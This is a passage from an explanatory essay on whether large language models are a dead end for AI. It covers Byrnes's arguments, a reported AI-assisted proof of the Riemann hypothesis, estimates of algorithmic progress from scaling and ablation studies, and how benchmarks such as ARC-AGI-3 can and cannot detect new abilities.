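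His explanation is that signals flow one way through a transformer, so within a single step each layer can build only on the layers before it. To understand an eigenvector (a direction that a matrix stretches without turning), a reader must first understand what a matrix is and then how to multiply by one. Suppose it takes ten layers to work out each new idea from the last. A model with 100 layers could work out ten ideas before it had to write its next token. It would then start again with the same parameters, so the textbook would be as hard to understand as before. A student's synapses change over months of studying the same books, and sentences that meant nothing to her in the first week become easy.

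The obvious reply is that the model can write down what it has worked out. Once it has written a clear explanation of matrices, it can understand them in fewer steps and build on them. Reinforcement learning could also teach a model to write explanations that suit the way it reads. Byrnes answers that the model's notes would be just another textbook, and that good textbooks already contain clear explanations.

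This answer seems too quick. A textbook is written for people, and notes that a model has learned to write for itself might work much better. But the person who replied to Byrnes agreed that current models would fail the test, and thought that learning to pass it through reinforcement learning might be very inefficient. They added that AI research may not need a new field of mathematics, because its main ideas are already in the training data and plenty of easy improvements remain.

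Nobody has run the experiment, though smaller versions would be affordable. Even a clear failure would support only a narrow form of the dead-end thesis. Byrnes warns readers not to conclude from this argument that LLMs can't scale to superintelligence. One commenter asked what would happen if a transformer's first layer could read the last layer's output for the previous token. This modest design change might remove much of the limit.

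Byrnes also doubts that imitation can create something new. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no shared language invented a sign language with its own grammar, but an LLM trained on data without grammatical language would not start producing it. A reader mentioned a 2017 experiment by Mordatch and Abbeel, in which simulated agents that had to cooperate developed a simple language of their own. The agents were rewarded for success and had no text to copy. Their language was far simpler than a human one, but the experiment suggests that creating a language depends on the kind of training. Companies now also train LLMs extensively with rewards.

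### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that controls how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove it but had raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey it. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

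Few people expected this. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that five weeks earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had said the problem needed "something beyond current AI", and that a week before the announcement the forecast on Metaculus was still 2035. In the discussion of Byrnes's 2025 essay, a reader who worked with mathematics had complained that OpenAI's o3 model gave a wrong proof more than 95% of the time when asked for a serious one.

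The proof most weakens the idea that LLMs cannot go far beyond what people already know. Byrnes had written in 2025 that their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text, which limits how far they can go. But Claude had no existing proof to imitate. This differs from the case in October 2025, when Marcus fairly mocked OpenAI in *Erdosgate* because the solutions that GPT-5 had "found" to a set of famous problems were already in the literature. Another of Byrnes's readers had suggested that LLMs might get past the limit because a program like Lean can be used to reward a model for a correct proof even when no person knows the answer.

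The proof also undermines Byrnes's prediction that LLMs would remain aids to researchers, like a search engine or a programming library, and would not find the next great algorithm themselves. Alpöge says that he guided the work to a promising combination of ideas, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". If an LLM can do that for the most famous problem in mathematics, it might do the same for a learning algorithm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues that the methods behind the proof should work for anything that can be tested, including the improvement of AI. But Lean checks a step in a proof almost at once, whereas finding out whether a new learning algorithm works at scale may take an expensive training run.

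The example still supports Byrnes's point that a solution can exist for a long time without anyone finding it, since this one took 167 years to find. We don't yet know whether it also supports his remark that a hard problem may have a short solution. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument greatly, but his attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

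The proof hardly affects LeCun's version of the dead-end thesis, since he already accepted that LLMs are good at mathematics. It also doesn't settle the linear-algebra argument. Tao had said in March that a proof would need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Alpöge describes combining an old argument about a related problem with tools from other parts of number theory, which sounds more like a new connection. A model could find such a connection using concepts from its training data. The proof also leaves open whether LLMs can complete large projects alone, because Alpöge chose the approach. The mathematician Steven Strogatz credited both Alpöge's skill at using AI and the model's ability.

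The August attempt gives a rough idea of what such work costs. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and produced 31 million tokens. At an assumed $50 per million tokens, the output cost $1,550, a small fraction of a mathematician's salary. This estimate leaves out the text the models read and the cost of training them, and it covers only the improved bound, not the full proof. Still, it makes the absurd-cost thesis hard to defend for mathematics. Patel's version of the thesis concerns jobs full of small tasks that no program can grade, and the proof has little bearing on those.

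The proof does not undermine the thesis that better algorithms are needed, but it is only weak evidence for it. Claude failed in August and succeeded in November, and a better model, more computation or Alpöge's guidance could each explain the difference.

### What a robot test could show

Robots could provide a test outside mathematics. Patel argues that algorithms hold back robotics more than hardware does, because a person can do useful work with an existing robot by remote control after very little practice. Byrnes says the same, and expects that a truly general AI would need no separate robotics research because it would work out how to use a new body within a few hours, as people do. According to IT之家, LeCun said in Seoul that nobody has yet built a robot that can do a task without any training.

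Suppose a general-purpose LLM with no special training in robotics controlled a simulated humanoid and succeeded in more than half of its attempts at some simple tasks.

Such a result would weaken the broad claim that language models are the wrong kind of system for the physical world. If knowledge gained mainly from text and images were useless for moving a body, the model should fail almost every time. The result would also count somewhat against Patel's view that today's developers have to go into a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes or fold laundry. But a simulator is much simpler than a real home, where cameras get dirty, objects slip, and a robot that falls over may break.

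LeCun's narrower claim, that LLMs predict the physical world badly, could still be true if the model often failed. The result would tell us even less about the absurd-cost thesis, because success in a simulator doesn't show what it would cost to make a robot reliable in every home and factory. It would be compatible with the better-algorithms thesis, but a score alone couldn't show how much of the performance came from better methods and how much from scale.

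A success rate also wouldn't measure improvement with practice, which is what Byrnes and Patel care about most. A person who drops the first three cups will usually stop dropping them by the end of the afternoon, and will still have the skill the next day. To test for this, researchers could give a model an unfamiliar robot, let it practise for several hours without help from engineers, and compare its first ten attempts with its last ten. They could repeat the comparison a week later, after the model had spent the time on other work.

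## Measuring the size of an algorithmic improvement

For tasks with a long record of results, such as recognising photographs and predicting text, researchers can try to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power. They usually express the effect of better methods as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computing power the old method would need to match the new one.

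Suppose an old method needs 6 × 10²² FLOP to reduce a model's error to a certain level, and a new one needs 2 × 10²². The new method's compute-equivalent gain is 3. If a company then uses it in a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the run's effective compute is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because the old method would need that much to match it. This assumes that a gain measured at around 10²² FLOP is the same at 10²⁴, and much of the recent debate about algorithmic progress is over whether that is true. The gain also can't be calculated if the old method could never reach the same result.

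### Estimates from the historical record

In 2020 Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI measured how much computation it took to train a network to match AlexNet, the leading image-recognition network of 2012. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the photographs in a standard test called ImageNet, and training it took about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. By 2019 a network called EfficientNet could do as well with 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or 44 times less. The computation needed had halved about every 15 months, but progress was uneven, and the gain over AlexNet rose from 11-fold in April 2017 to 21-fold less than three months later. Progress was faster on other tasks. The transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less computation after three years.

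For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used published results instead of retraining old networks. They collected the errors of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, along with each model's size and amount of training data. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla scaling law in which parameters and data become more effective every year:

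effective parameters = parameters × e^(rate × years)

effective data = data × e^(rate × years)

The two rates can differ, and together they determine how fast effective compute grows when actual computing power stays the same. On this estimate, the computing power needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is an improvement by a factor of about 2.7 each year. Over roughly a decade, this compounds to a factor of 22,000, the best-known figure in the field. Ho and colleagues gave it for 2014 to 2023, though later work often quotes it for 2012 to 2023. Actual computing power grew about a millionfold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold.

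The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues point out that their data doesn't directly show even a 10,000-fold gain, partly because early researchers trained few very large models for later, more efficient ones to match. Their method also can't distinguish better algorithms from better training text, since both let a model reach the same error with fewer tokens.

A possibly more serious problem is that companies choose how much data to use partly on the basis of how good their algorithms are, as Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The fit attributes falling errors partly to growing resources and partly to the passing of time, and it counts the part attributed to time as algorithmic progress. Suppose a company with excellent algorithms can release a leading model without much data, while a weaker rival makes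 up for its algorithms with a huge dataset. Extra data will then seem less useful than it is, and the fit will give too much credit to algorithms. If the companies with the best algorithms also have the largest datasets, the fit will give algorithms too little credit.

In Whitfill's simulations, a true improvement of 45% a year could appear as 16.5% or as 93%, depending on the direction of this effect. Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues' estimate is too high. The scaling exponent for data was about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in their fit. They divide by this exponent to calculate the rate of progress, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too fast. Correcting this would mean that computing needs halved about every six years, and would reduce the total gain from 22,000-fold to about 3-fold.

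Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate because the exponents could differ for other reasons. It is probably too severe, since experiments have found a gain larger than 3 even in very small networks.

### Taking a modern network apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions account for the 22,000-fold improvement. They ran ablation experiments on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one and measuring how much more computing power the network needed to reach the same error.

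Most components made little difference. Transformers rescale their numbers to keep them in a stable range, and modern ones do this before each block of computation instead of after it. That change gave the largest gain, a factor of 1.87. AdamW, a version of Adam, gave a factor of 1.67 over a simpler training method. A newer way of marking each token's position gave 1.44, and a newer function inside the units gave 1.17. Different schedules for shrinking the step size during training changed the result by less than 5%.

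The combined gain is smaller than the product of these individual gains, contrary to the usual assumption. Multiplying the individual estimates predicted that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older recurrent design it replaced, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. For four changes made to the transformer since 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55 times and the measured gain was 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component may work worse in a modern network than it did alongside the parts it was designed for. Testing components one at a time therefore exaggerates how much each has contributed.

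Some improvements were too hard to test on small networks, so the researchers took rough figures from other studies: 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these three figures and 7.9 together gives about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Why a gain can grow with scale

The missing factor could come from an invention whose gain increases with computing power. Suppose each method's error falls towards the same floor, the error that would remain with unlimited resources. With computing power C, the error above that floor is:

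old method: a × C^(−p)

new method: b × C^(−q)

Here a and b are constants, and p and q are the scaling exponents. Let c be the smaller amount of computing power with which the new method matches the old one. Then:

a × C^(−p) = b × c^(−q)

c = (b/a)^(1/q) × C^(p/q)

The compute-equivalent gain is C divided by c:

gain = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

If the exponents are equal, C^(1 − p/q) is always 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, its gain grows with C. If it has the smaller exponent, its gain shrinks as C grows, and eventually the new method becomes worse than the old one.

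Gundlach and colleagues estimated the exponents by training transformers and LSTMs of many sizes. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers, with constants of 39.7 and 86.2. The power of C in the gain is therefore 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, so the gain nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power. Putting the rounded values into the formula gives:

| Computing power used by the LSTM | Gain from the modern transformer |
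|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 26 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 94 |
| 10²² FLOP | 340 |

A transformer with the four newer components replaced by older ones had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's. The changes since 2017 therefore seem to give roughly the same small gain at any scale, while the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers grows with scale.

For their historical estimates, Gundlach and colleagues start with the transformer's compute budget and calculate how much more compute an LSTM would need to match its performance. At typical 2017 budgets, the LSTM would need about 77 times as much. At their 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, it would need 352 times as much, even compared with an early transformer whose model size and training data were poorly balanced.

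Correcting the balance between model size and training data gave another gain that depends on scale, without changing the network's design. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for using extra computing power mostly to train larger models. With ten times as much computing power, a developer following the rule would use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much data. The Chinchilla study found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. Following the 2020 rule wasted little computing power in small models but more as models grew. At the 2023 computing budget, correcting it was equivalent to having about 3.7 times as much computing power.

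Improvements that don't depend on scale add a factor of 2.6, bringing the total improvement to a factor of 3,360, or about 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023. The transformer and the better balance account for 88% of this on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally. Progress may have come mostly from these two inventions becoming more valuable as companies bought more chips, rather than from a steady stream of new inventions.

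### How reliable are the large gains?

The figures of 77 and 352 are extrapolations from very small models. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had about 20 million. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The 2023 budget is roughly 10,000 times larger.

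Small errors in the exponents change the total a lot over such a long extrapolation. Varying the difference between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485 to 35,860, a range that includes the 22,000 the calculation was meant to explain. An earlier version of the calculation gave 6,930, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Researchers have also spent much more time learning to scale transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. But the test networks processed only 128 tokens at a time, and transformers may have a larger advantage on long texts.

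The evidence that the transformer's gain grows as error falls is much better than the evidence for the gain's exact size. Within the range the researchers tested, the gain already rose from 7.9 at a high error to 29 at a lower one.

Mixture-of-experts designs may also gain more at larger scales, although Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant factor of 2. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by another research group, Forethought, cites one estimate of a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and another of a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ on the size of the gain, but in both it increases with computing power.

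*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest post published by Epoch AI, describes how a team at the University of Chicago's XLab also tried to distinguish gains that need scale from those that don't. The team added newer components to a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention (a faster way of computing attention on a chip) together gave a 3.5-fold gain. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, gave no gain in training. The team estimated from earlier studies that the transformer itself gave a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale.

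The experiments suggest that some improvements help even small models, but they can't show that others help only at larger scale, because the team tested only one size of model. Josephson acknowledges that the classification relied on other studies. The result for multi-query attention is especially weak evidence, since this technique is mainly meant to make a finished model run more efficiently.

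### Progress at a fixed budget

If gains depend on scale, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress. The measured rate also depends on which older method is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more computing power than the last. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

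A laboratory whose budget never grew would have seen much slower progress than a leading company. Forethought, using the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months at the growing budgets companies actually had, but every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to transformers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives a much lower rate, about 9% a year, by counting only improvements that don't depend on scale. That is too low for a laboratory with a fixed budget, because it excludes the transformer's entire gain, part of which small models also get.

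History may also be a poor guide to what researchers could do with a fixed budget. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers developed algorithms suited to large scale because computing power was growing. If it stopped growing, they might look harder for methods that get more out of small training runs.

### Better algorithms or better data?

Most historical estimates count better training data as algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data accounts for most of the improvement, although he saw signs that new network designs and training methods were starting to contribute more.

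Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text. They trained new models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 text came from across the web, and its makers used a trained program to select the pages most likely to improve a model. Moving from the oldest text to the newest gave a gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for moving from the oldest recipe to the newest.

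Patel and Han describe the gains from recipe and data as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. But the two improvements together gave a gain of only 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. That is a third of the 44 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7. As with Gundlach and colleagues' components, multiplying separate gains overstates the total.

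The result may not hold for the largest models. A small model can store little, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one may learn more from a bigger collection of lower average quality. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped when computing power was limited but did harm once there was enough of it. Patel and Han also think better recipes mattered mainly because they kept very large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and so made them possible, a benefit that an experiment with small models would miss.

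Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can make progress look faster than it is. It greatly reduces the computing power needed to produce another model with similar abilities, but not the computing power needed to reach those abilities for the first time. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a model called BERT and took 3% of the computing power to train. Since someone had to train BERT first, the two models together took 103% of BERT's computing power. Counting only DistilBERT's training would make this look like a more than 30-fold improvement.

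### Estimates from benchmarks

Estimates based on how well models predict text say little about mathematics or programming. Individual benchmarks cover such skills, but models soon score close to 100% on them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale and used it to rate 179 models. They then assumed that:

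capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

The slope k measures how much additional computation helps, and b rises as methods improve. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, since the models in each generation shared the same methods and data. On average, k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain was a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

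The estimate is very sensitive to the slope, k. The Llama 2 models gave a slope of 0.20 and a gain of about 4x a year, while the Llama 3.1 models gave a slope of 0.12 and a gain of about 20x. With statistical error included, the estimates ranged from 1x to 50x a year. The method also assumes k never changes, so it can't detect improvements that work better at larger scales.

Aaron Scher reaches an even higher estimate in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* by measuring how fast the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls after a model first reaches it. One reader objected that the result depends heavily on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers had apparently used enormous amounts of computing power to make up for inefficient methods, so the models were easy to match with less. Epoch AI describes an extreme case of this problem. GPT-5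 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the computing power. A fivefold gain every month would compound to more than 200 million-fold in a year.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, allowed for such differences between developers. They studied 809 models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and estimated how much of the variation came from computing power, release date and developer. Progress shared by the whole field was worth a factor of 7.5, or about 3.4 times a year, between the first period, centred on early 2023, and the last, centred on late 2024.

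Differences between individual models were larger. Among models from the same developer, after adjusting for computing power and release date, those near the top were still 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. Some of this gap may reflect how closely a model's training matched the test. With variation this large, comparing two famous models can give almost any rate of progress.

Mertens and colleagues also found that algorithms mattered most for models that use little computing power. Among the major developers, the computing power needed to reach a fixed, low score fell by a factor of 50. For the best models, computing power grew about 5,000-fold and accounted for 80% to 90% of their performance.

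### Adding post-training

None of these estimates fully accounts for post-training, which follows pre-training and teaches models to reason at length. A 2025 study by Ho and Berg, included in Epoch AI's review, estimated that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from ten times more pre-training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes this improvement as being as big as the one from the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. But reasoning models also use much more computing power for each answer, which a comparison of training compute leaves out.

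A single tenfold jump doesn't establish a yearly rate. Anthropic has informally put post-training gains at threefold a year, without explaining how it got that figure. Companies publish too little about their post-training for outsiders to calculate a reliable trend. Forethought suspects that these gains also depend on scale, because reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, and small models stop improving much earlier. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the gain changes with computing power for pre-training, but no one has done this for post-training.

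Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's review and led two of the earlier studies, personally guesses that the rate for all training, including post-training, is a factor of around 10 a year. Ho gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could explain such a rate, because it would amount to a factor of a million over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks better data and gains that grow with scale probably explain much of the difference.

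The table converts the main estimates to yearly gains:

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Matching AlexNet on images, 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Predicting text at growing budgets, 2012–2023, largely extrapolated | 2.1 |
| Patel and Han | Easy benchmarks with small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6 |
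| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks combined | 6 (range 1 to 50) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers on MMLU-Pro, 2023–2024 | 3.4 |
| Anson Ho, for Epoch AI | Personal best guess for all training, including post-training | 10 (range 2 to 50) |

Several of these numbers are close to 3, but that is weaker confirmation than it seems because similar rates can measure different things, as Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. For example, another widely quoted figure of 3 times a year is the rate at which the cost of running models falls, a decline Byrnes attributes mostly to distillation. A company could achieve that saving every year without getting better at training a more capable model.

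## Improvements that a single number does not describe

A compute-equivalent gain of 10 could mean that a company can train the same model for a tenth of the money. It could also mean that a new method is ten times as efficient today and will be a hundred times as efficient once the company buys more chips. It can't describe a model that learns something earlier models could not have learned at any price. To judge how far current methods are from human-level AI, it helps to separate five kinds of improvement:

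- A constant saving cuts the computing power needed for a result by the same factor at every scale.
- A better scaling exponent makes error fall faster as computing power grows, so the saving grows too.
- A lower error floor reduces the error that would remain with unlimited resources.
- A lower need for data lets a model reach the same skill from fewer examples, even if training takes more computing power.
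- A new ability is something the old method could not do with any amount of computing power or data.

Suppose an old method's error is 1 + C^(−0.1), where C is computing power in multiples of a small test run. The table shows the compute-equivalent gain from three possible replacements. One needs a third of the computing power to reach the same error, one has an exponent of −0.13 instead of −0.1, and one has an error floor of 0.9 instead of 1.

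| Improvement | C = 1 | C = 1,000 | C = 1 million | C = 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant saving | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Better exponent | 1 | 8 | 63 | 1,000 |
| Lower floor | 2.9 | 9 | 160 | The old method can never match it |

A researcher who did only the smallest run would think the better exponent didn't help and would mistake the lower floor for a constant saving.

A useful improvement can even have a compute-equivalent gain below 1. Suppose an old method trains a model on a billion words once, and a new method trains a model of the same size to the same skill by going through 100 million words 20 times. The new method needs a tenth of the data but processes two billion words, so it uses twice the computing power and its compute-equivalent gain is 0.5.

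### Classifying real improvements

An optimiser is the rule that turns slopes into weight changes. Gundlach and colleagues found that Adam's advantage over a simpler method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), did not change with scale. The size of that advantage is less certain, because another study they cite found that SGD nearly matched Adam with the right settings. But Gundlach's team also found it almost impossible to scale up a transformer trained with SGD on batches of more than 128 examples. Large training runs use big batches to keep thousands of chips busy, so the choice of optimiser may determine whether such a run is practical, even if it saves little computation.

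The transformer is the best example of a design with a better scaling exponent. An earlier study of speech models also found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs. Such improvements seem to be rare, since several other comparisons of network designs found nearly equal exponents.

A gain can also grow with scale because it comes from correcting a mistake. For example, correcting the 2020 rule for balancing model size and data helped the largest models most, but developers can't repeat that gain.

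A model that reads only the last 100 words of a detective novel cannot use a clue from the first chapter, so its error floor is higher than that of a model that reads the whole book. Inventions that made long inputs practical may therefore have lowered the floor, even though researchers usually treat it as the unpredictability of the text itself, which no method can reduce. Byrnes gives these inventions their own category in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* and thinks they are very important, but he found no good estimate of their value.

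Reasoning before answering is harder to classify. One can treat it as a saving in computing power, because early reasoning models gained about as much on some tests as they would have from ten times more pre-training. Suppose an ordinary model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. If a program can check the answers, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of including a correct one. Training the model to succeed on its first attempt then reduces the number of attempts needed by a factor of roughly a thousand. Patel describes reinforcement learning in much this way in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, with developers using computing power to find good answers and then training the model to produce them.

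On the other hand, some problems need more successive steps than a network has layers, and the network may be too unlikely to guess the answer in any practical number of attempts. Larger models trained only to predict text made little progress on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and scores rose sharply once models reasoned before answering. Researchers could test whether reasoning reduces the compute needed for a problem or adds a new ability by giving an old model thousands of attempts at each problem. Reasoning reduces the compute needed for problems the old model sometimes solves, and is in practice a new ability for those it never solves.

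A model with fixed parameters retains nothing once its text and notes are gone, so continual learning looks like a clearer case of a new ability. But developers could retrain a model every night on what it did that day, mixed with older data. If that worked, continual learning would only be a way to get the same result with much less compute. If it failed because a day's work contains too few examples of each lesson, the missing improvement would be learning from less data.

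### Tests for each kind

To tell a constant saving from a better exponent, researchers train both methods at several sizes, subtract the floor from each error, and plot the results against computing power on logarithmic scales. Each method should give a nearly straight line. Parallel lines indicate a constant saving, while different slopes indicate different exponents.

The weak point of this test is the floor, because Gundlach and colleagues subtracted the same value, 1.9, from the errors of both transformers and LSTMs. If transformers have a lower floor, part of that difference would appear as a better exponent. Exponents from different studies are also hard to compare. Theirs was 0.093 for transformers, close to the exponent in another study that split text into tokens in the same way, but the Chinchilla study's was 0.154 with different tokens and data. A method might also do worse than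 others in small runs and better in large ones, and researchers who couldn't afford the large runs could then miss it.

Researchers can measure how much data a method needs by fixing the training text and allowing unlimited computing power, roughly as the BabyLM Challenge does. They can then report how many times as much text the old method would need to match the new one.

Testing whether a model learns during use requires a sequence of tasks. Researchers could give one copy of a model 100 related jobs in order, and give a second copy the same jobs with no memory of the previous ones. If the first copy learns, its lead over the second should grow from job to job. Researchers could then repeat the early jobs to check whether the first copy has forgotten how to do them, and delete its notes to check whether it stored what it learned anywhere else.

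New abilities are the hardest to test for, because people don't know in advance which ones to look for. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. The table doesn't include programming, mathematics or answering questions about a text, which were among the most important abilities of language models in 2025.

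### What ARC-AGI-3 can detect

The interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 come closer to testing for new abilities, because players have to discover each game's rules and goal. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Results* with scores reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The latter come from ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model carry forward only its own notes.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, leaderboard | ARC-AGI-3, standard software |
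|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.1% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.8% | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.8% | – |

In March 2026 no leading model scored even 1%. This looks like the sudden arrival of a new ability, but the scoring exaggerates the jump. For each level, the score is:

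score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that needs ten times as many actions as a person therefore scores 1%, and becoming ten times as efficient would raise its score to 100%. The scoring probably doesn't explain the whole change. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, ARC Prize planned to stop models at five times the number of actions a human takes. A model that finished a level within that limit would earn at least 4% for it, so the early models must have failed to finish most levels.

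Changing the software around a model can also raise its score sharply. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 when the software discarded its reasoning after every action, and 38.3% when the software kept the reasoning and summarised older material. The model's parameters were the same in both cases.

Targeted training data is another possible cause. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, developed after the format of the puzzles became public, scored 30.2% on them in July, when the previous official record was 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this result with those on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, where Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. When one game combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. These results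 are consistent with training on similar puzzles, although nobody outside Anthropic knows what data the company used.

The smaller models' low scores suggest that scale matters too. Some of them do well on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but almost completely fail interactive puzzles. If they share most of their methods with larger models, the ability depends on reaching a certain size or amount of training, and the jump in scores is not evidence of a new algorithm. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can create new ideas.

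### Abilities and the error curve

OpenAI's chief scientist argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should track progress more simply, by comparing their models' log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 37%, and 0.76 means 47%.

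Large changes in ability accompanied these small changes in prediction. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and that GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written reasoning. A later model began solving long-standing mathematical problems after an upgrade to about 0.76. Pachocki says nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. An ability can therefore be new to users even though the method behind it has improved only gradually.

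The curve also leaves out some improvements. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. At that rate, it falls by less than 0.07 in three years, yet models learned to reason at length during that period. The measurements cover models before post-training, so they exclude most of the improvement from reasoning.

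Since February 2026 the error has fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast as before. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to AI doing research. A plot of error against time can't show whether the cause was larger training runs, a constant saving or a better exponent. To tell, outsiders would need to know how much computing power was used for each model. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, so training on more or better code could account for part of the drop.

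### Better data or better algorithms?

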